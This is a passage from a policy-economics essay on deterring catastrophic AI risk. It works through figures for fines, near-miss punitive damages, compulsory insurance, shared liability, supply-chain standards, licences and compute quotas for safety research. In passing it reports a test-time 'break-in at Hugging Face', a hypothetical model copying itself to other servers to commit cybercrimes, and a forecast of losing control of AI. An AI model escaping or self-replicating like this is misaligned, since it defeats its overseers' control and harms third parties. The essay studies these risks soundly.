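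A fine based on conduct could be much smaller and still work. Suppose inspectors check one company in four each year and fine it if it has spent less than $35.2 million on safety. Obeying the rule would cost Baker's company about $14 million a year more than ignoring it, after allowing for the lower risk of ruin, so a fine of about $56 million would be enough to make it comply. A company that can lose $400 billion can easily pay that, and the courts would still exist to collect it. Regular inspections would also give every company a record to learn from. The company's own estimate of the danger would hardly matter, because it would owe the fine for underspending whether or not it believed an accident was possible.

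The regulator's estimate, however, would matter a great deal. Someone has to decide that $35.2 million is the right amount, or which precautions it should buy, and Shavell warns that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise it. Even a well-chosen rule does not make a company pay for the expected harm that remains after it complies, so a developer could meet every requirement and still go ahead with a model that society would be better off without.

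## Penalties and rules that act before harm

Like fines for missing precautions, insurance, shared liability and direct controls can act before a catastrophe. They differ in what they cost a company today and in what a regulator must know to use them.

### How large the fine has to be

In Baker's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, raising the company's safety spending from $13.3 million to the $35.2 million that is best for society would cost it $13.9 million, after allowing for the fall in its own expected loss. It will obey a rule that requires this if the expected penalty is higher:

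fine > $13.9 million ÷ chance of detection

A fine of about $46 million is enough if the regulator detects 30 percent of violations, but it has to be about $278 million if the regulator detects only 5 percent. Both are tiny fractions of $5 trillion because the expected fine only has to exceed the cost of obeying. The table shows the same calculation for a more harmful accident and for more expensive precautions.

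| Case | Cost of obeying, after the company's own savings | Fine needed at 30% detection | Fine needed at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's example | $13.9 million | $46 million | $278 million |
| The accident does $16 trillion of harm | $23.6 million | $79 million | $471 million |
| Cutting the risk tenfold costs $200 million instead of $20 million | $119 million | $397 million | $2.4 billion |

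More than tripling the harm raises the necessary fine by only 70 percent, while making precautions ten times as expensive raises it more than eightfold. A legislator choosing a maximum fine therefore needs to know what precautions cost. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small in all three cases, even if every violation were discovered. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the EU's maximum is $393 million, which would be enough in the first case if the Commission imposed it for one violation in 28. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to be above 35 percent.

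Managers who thought an attack impossible would spend nothing voluntarily, so complying would cost them the full $35.2 million. With a 30 percent chance of detection, a $120 million fine would persuade even these managers to comply.

The regulator still has to choose a sensible standard. Requiring only $20 million of spending would leave society about $26 million worse off than at the best level, while requiring $50 million, an error of about the same size, would leave it only about $8 million worse off. In this example, a regulator in doubt should err toward requiring too much. But a real rule has to name precautions, since a company can meet a spending target with useless purchases.

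Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between rules that act before harm and lawsuits after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed any company's assets and leave no court to hear the case, which favours regulation. But developers know much more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. Shavell concluded that a combination of the two is often best.

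Regulators don't have to write every standard themselves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards can already influence what US courts consider reasonable care. Courts may also demand more than an industry usually does. In 1932, one held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. But a court can only reach that conclusion after an accident, so lawsuits are a poor way to discover which precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

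### Charging the catastrophe to a near miss

Weil's proposal tries to keep the advantages of liability by making companies pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller, related accident happens. The court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, calculated as follows:

punitive damages = chance of the catastrophe × harm the company could not pay for ÷ chance of the smaller accident

In Baker's example, the company could pay $400 billion of the $5 trillion, leaving $4.6 trillion unpaid. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack, the expected unpaid harm is $460 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of causing a minor break-in. Punitive damages for the break-in would then be $460 million divided by 1/100, or $46 billion, which the company could pay. It would have as much reason to remove the weakness as if it could pay for the whole catastrophe.

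The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of a minor break-in were 1 in 1,000, the award would be $460 billion, more than the company could lose. With these figures, a minor break-in has to be at least 11.5 times as likely as the catastrophe.

The court also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If it decided on 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise from $46 billion to $460 billion and bankrupt the company. Expert estimates of AI risk vary by more than a factor of ten. The Constitution is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that it allows few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. If the break-in did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $100 million.

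Another difficulty is that the damages encourage a company to prevent the smaller accident, which may not prevent the larger one. The proposal seems well suited to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, since better isolation of test systems should help prevent both small and large escapes. But a filter that stops customers from using a model for petty fraud may not stop an expert from using it to build a weapon. A company that faces a $46 billion bill for a minor accident also has a strong reason to hide it, so the proposal would need a duty to report accidents, with a separate penalty for concealing them.

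### Compulsory insurance

With insurance, a company pays every year for the risk of a future accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to buy it, as the US does for nuclear power. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and only the developer would be liable, which would reduce the number of lawsuits. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability, because insuring an unlimited risk would be too expensive.

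Suppose the law capped the liability of Baker's company at $1 trillion and required it to insure the whole amount. If the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $100 million a year without any precautions. The company would do best to spend $21.2 million on safety, which would reduce its premium to $8.7 million. The remaining expected harm would be about $43 million, compared with $109 million without insurance. But if the premium did not depend on the company's precautions, insurance would make the problem worse.

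The insurer therefore has to know how careful its customer is. There are too few nuclear accidents for insurers to rely on past claims, so they study how an accident could happen, send specialised engineers to inspect the plants, and share their findings with the operators. A mutual insurer, which the operators own together, requires its members to join an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one company ignored the industry body's warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

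A liability cap has to be high enough to preserve the incentive to spend on safety. Trout (2024) recommends setting it well above what developers could pay, and suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would hardly make them more careful. That was reasonable when OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth less than $200 billion. Baker's company can lose $400 billion, so a $200 billion cap would reduce its safety budget from $13.3 million to $7.2 million, even with a perfectly priced premium. A cap of a trillion dollars or more might prevent this reduction, but insurers may be unable to cover it. US nuclear law limits liability to the insurance available to the industry, and Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap doesn't limit the harm itself.

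Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm overall. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so the insurer's inspections and conditions have to prevent more harm than the lost incentive did. Insurers can help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than customers. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes.

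The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who found signs that US companies had moved hazardous work into small firms with few assets. Trout also cites Boomhower, who found that an insurance requirement for Texas oil and gas producers improved the environmental record of small firms. US car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But in other cases, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and conceal information.

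Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and encouraging developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A company could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper but could benefit from such a law.

Compulsory insurance is simple for the regulator, who mainly has to check that each developer has a policy. It also helps when developers underestimate the danger, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate. But the insurer has to estimate a probability that nobody knows. For $1 trillion of cover, the expected annual payout is $100 million if the chance of an accident each year is 1 in 10,000, and $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. Even if the premium is partly a guess, an insurer that inspects a developer closely might learn which precautions lower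 the risk.

### Making rivals share the bill

If one developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the law could make the others contribute. US nuclear operators already must do this when an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. Friedman proposes a similar rule for frontier developers, modelled on the state funds through which US insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

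Suppose there are five companies like Baker's, each with $400 billion to lose. Together they could pay $2 trillion. The company that takes the risk still can't lose more than $400 billion, so its incentive is unchanged, but its behaviour gives each of the other four an expected loss of $8.7 million. If all five could agree on that company's safety budget and share the cost, they would choose $27.2 million instead of $13.3 million.

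The companies would have to inspect one another's work to reach such an agreement, and companies in a race have good reason to resist that. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, hire outside auditors and perhaps form a mutual insurer. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law. The other companies would normally pay only once the responsible company had nothing left, which is meant to keep companies from relying on their rivals' money.

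The formula is the weakest part of the proposal because it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a company is more than how careful it is. A large developer could improve its precautions without reducing its share. The rivals may also be unable to pay, since a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI would reduce the value of all five companies. The regulator would need little technical knowledge to apply the rule, but companies would pay nothing until after a catastrophe unless they bought insurance beforehand.

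### Minimum standards in a supply chain

Many companies build products on models that another company trained, so a safety standard has to specify who must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard for the companies that adapt a model can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, a developer first raises the product's safety from zero to a, at a cost of a². A specialist, such as a firm that adapts the product for hospitals, then raises it from a to b, at a cost of (b − a)². The product earns b in revenue. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no standard, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

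Suppose the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49. The developer can then do nothing for safety, because it knows that the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a standard of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter.

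Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have gained by doing less. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why companies sometimes call for regulation.

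In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, whether it applies to the supplier of an AI model or to the businesses that use it. The two models make different assumptions about how those businesses respond.

The specialist in the first model gains the same revenue from every unit of safety, but each further unit it adds costs more. Without a standard, it therefore adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer provides. If the developer cuts back, the final product is less safe and earns less, so the developer has a reason not to. A standard weakens that reason because it forces the specialist to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, each unit of investment costs a business the same but brings less benefit as total investment grows. The businesses therefore top up the supplier's work to a fixed target even without a standard. A standard below that target changes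 nothing, and a higher one makes them add more.

The papers also differ in when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' work, the companies agree on how to share revenue before either invests, and in the later version backfiring persists even when the companies can bargain over the shares. Tsoy's supplier invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge more for a safer model.

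Neither model was built for catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and in both models companies profit from safety because it raises the product's earnings or reduces what accidents cost them. A precaution that protects only strangers may earn nothing, so companies might skip it without a standard. In that case a standard can't backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, because they find that standards backfire only when companies would have invested something in safety anyway. Standards that apply only to the developer don't backfire in their model either, and the EU, California and New York all place their main catastrophic-risk duties on developers.

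### Licences, orders and personal liability

A licence requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. This requirement can cost the company a lot even if the regulator never fines it. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $110 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth (a hypothetical figure), each day of waiting for approval would cost about $11 million in sales, and five days would cost more than the $46 million fine in Baker's example.

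A licence can stop a company that couldn't pay for the harm or doesn't believe in the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues found this for a rule that permits a full release only after a limited test. But the regulator has to judge the model before many people have used it, and the developer supplies most of the evidence. A licence required only for releases also wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

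Orders to stop or withdraw a model require less foresight, since the regulator only has to recognise a serious problem once it appears. Only careless companies bear the cost, which is large. But an order comes too late if an accident does its damage within hours, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

A growth cap like TD Bank's would be a severe penalty for a fast-growing AI developer. If a cap had held OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to its level a year earlier, the company would have lost about $6.5 billion in sales that quarter. A bank supervisor can read a bank's assets from its accounts, but an AI regulator would have to choose what to cap, such as computing power or the number of users, and find a way to check it.

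Personal liability is a poor way to make someone pay for a catastrophe, because executives have even less money than their companies. It works better for enforcing rules about conduct, for example by banning or imprisoning a manager who lies to a regulator about a safety test. Shareholders can raise a manager's pay to offset the risk of a fine, but they can't serve the manager's prison sentence. But the regulator has to prove who knew what, which is difficult in a large company. The research on bank supervision offers little support for personal liability, so the case for it rests more on theory than evidence.

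### A required share of computing power

Regulators could also tell developers how much of their computing power to use for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models such a rule over 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, the modeled company uses 50 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

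Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk, so early work is worth more. Extra computing power has diminishing returns. If s is the share that goes to safety research, knowledge grows at this speed, compared with a share of 5 percent:

½ + ½·√(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning comes from models the company already runs and needs no dedicated computing power. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

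Gan takes the starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if the company makes no changes. The rules in the table limit how much value customers lose during the 18 months, as a percentage of what they would otherwise have received, and let the company take computing power from capability research. The figures assume that once the period ends, customers can use all the computing power that research no longer needs.

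| Value that customers give up | Risk with a fixed safety share | Risk with a share that changes over time | Longest delay with a changing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | None |
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% | Almost none |
| 34.5% | 41% | 34% | 1 month |
| 69.1% | 28% | 21% | 3 months |

Under the best rule at 11.5 percent, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5 percent halfway through the advance in capability. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a rule of this kind reduces it to 14 percent.

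Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays better products. Gan finds that some computing power should be taken from capability research when it uses more than about 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests slowing capability research, although the figure also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

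These percentages, like Jones's, depend on untested assumptions about how well safety research works. Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues, a fixed-share rule that costs customers 11.5 percent leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

The regulator would not need to know exactly how productive safety research is. Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work did not also make models more capable, choosing a share without knowing which set was true raised the risk by less than 0.3 percentage points over the best choice. When safety work did advance capability, the difference was as much as 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent limit. The regulator's main task would therefore be to decide what counts as safety research, which companies already find hard. Anthropic, for example, plans its computing power as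 a single pool and does not assess it by task.

So far, such commitments have been voluntary. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible the following year. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal monitoring and independent audits but does not set a share of computing power for safety.

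Fines alone would have to be very large to enforce a binding share. For a company with Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter, moving another 9.8 percent of its computing power to safety would divert almost $4 billion worth a year. If the company valued that computing power at cost, gained nothing from the safety work and had a 30 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $13 billion to deter it from breaking the rule. The EU's maximum fine, based on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, was only about $1 billion, so a regulator would probably also need the power to stop training.
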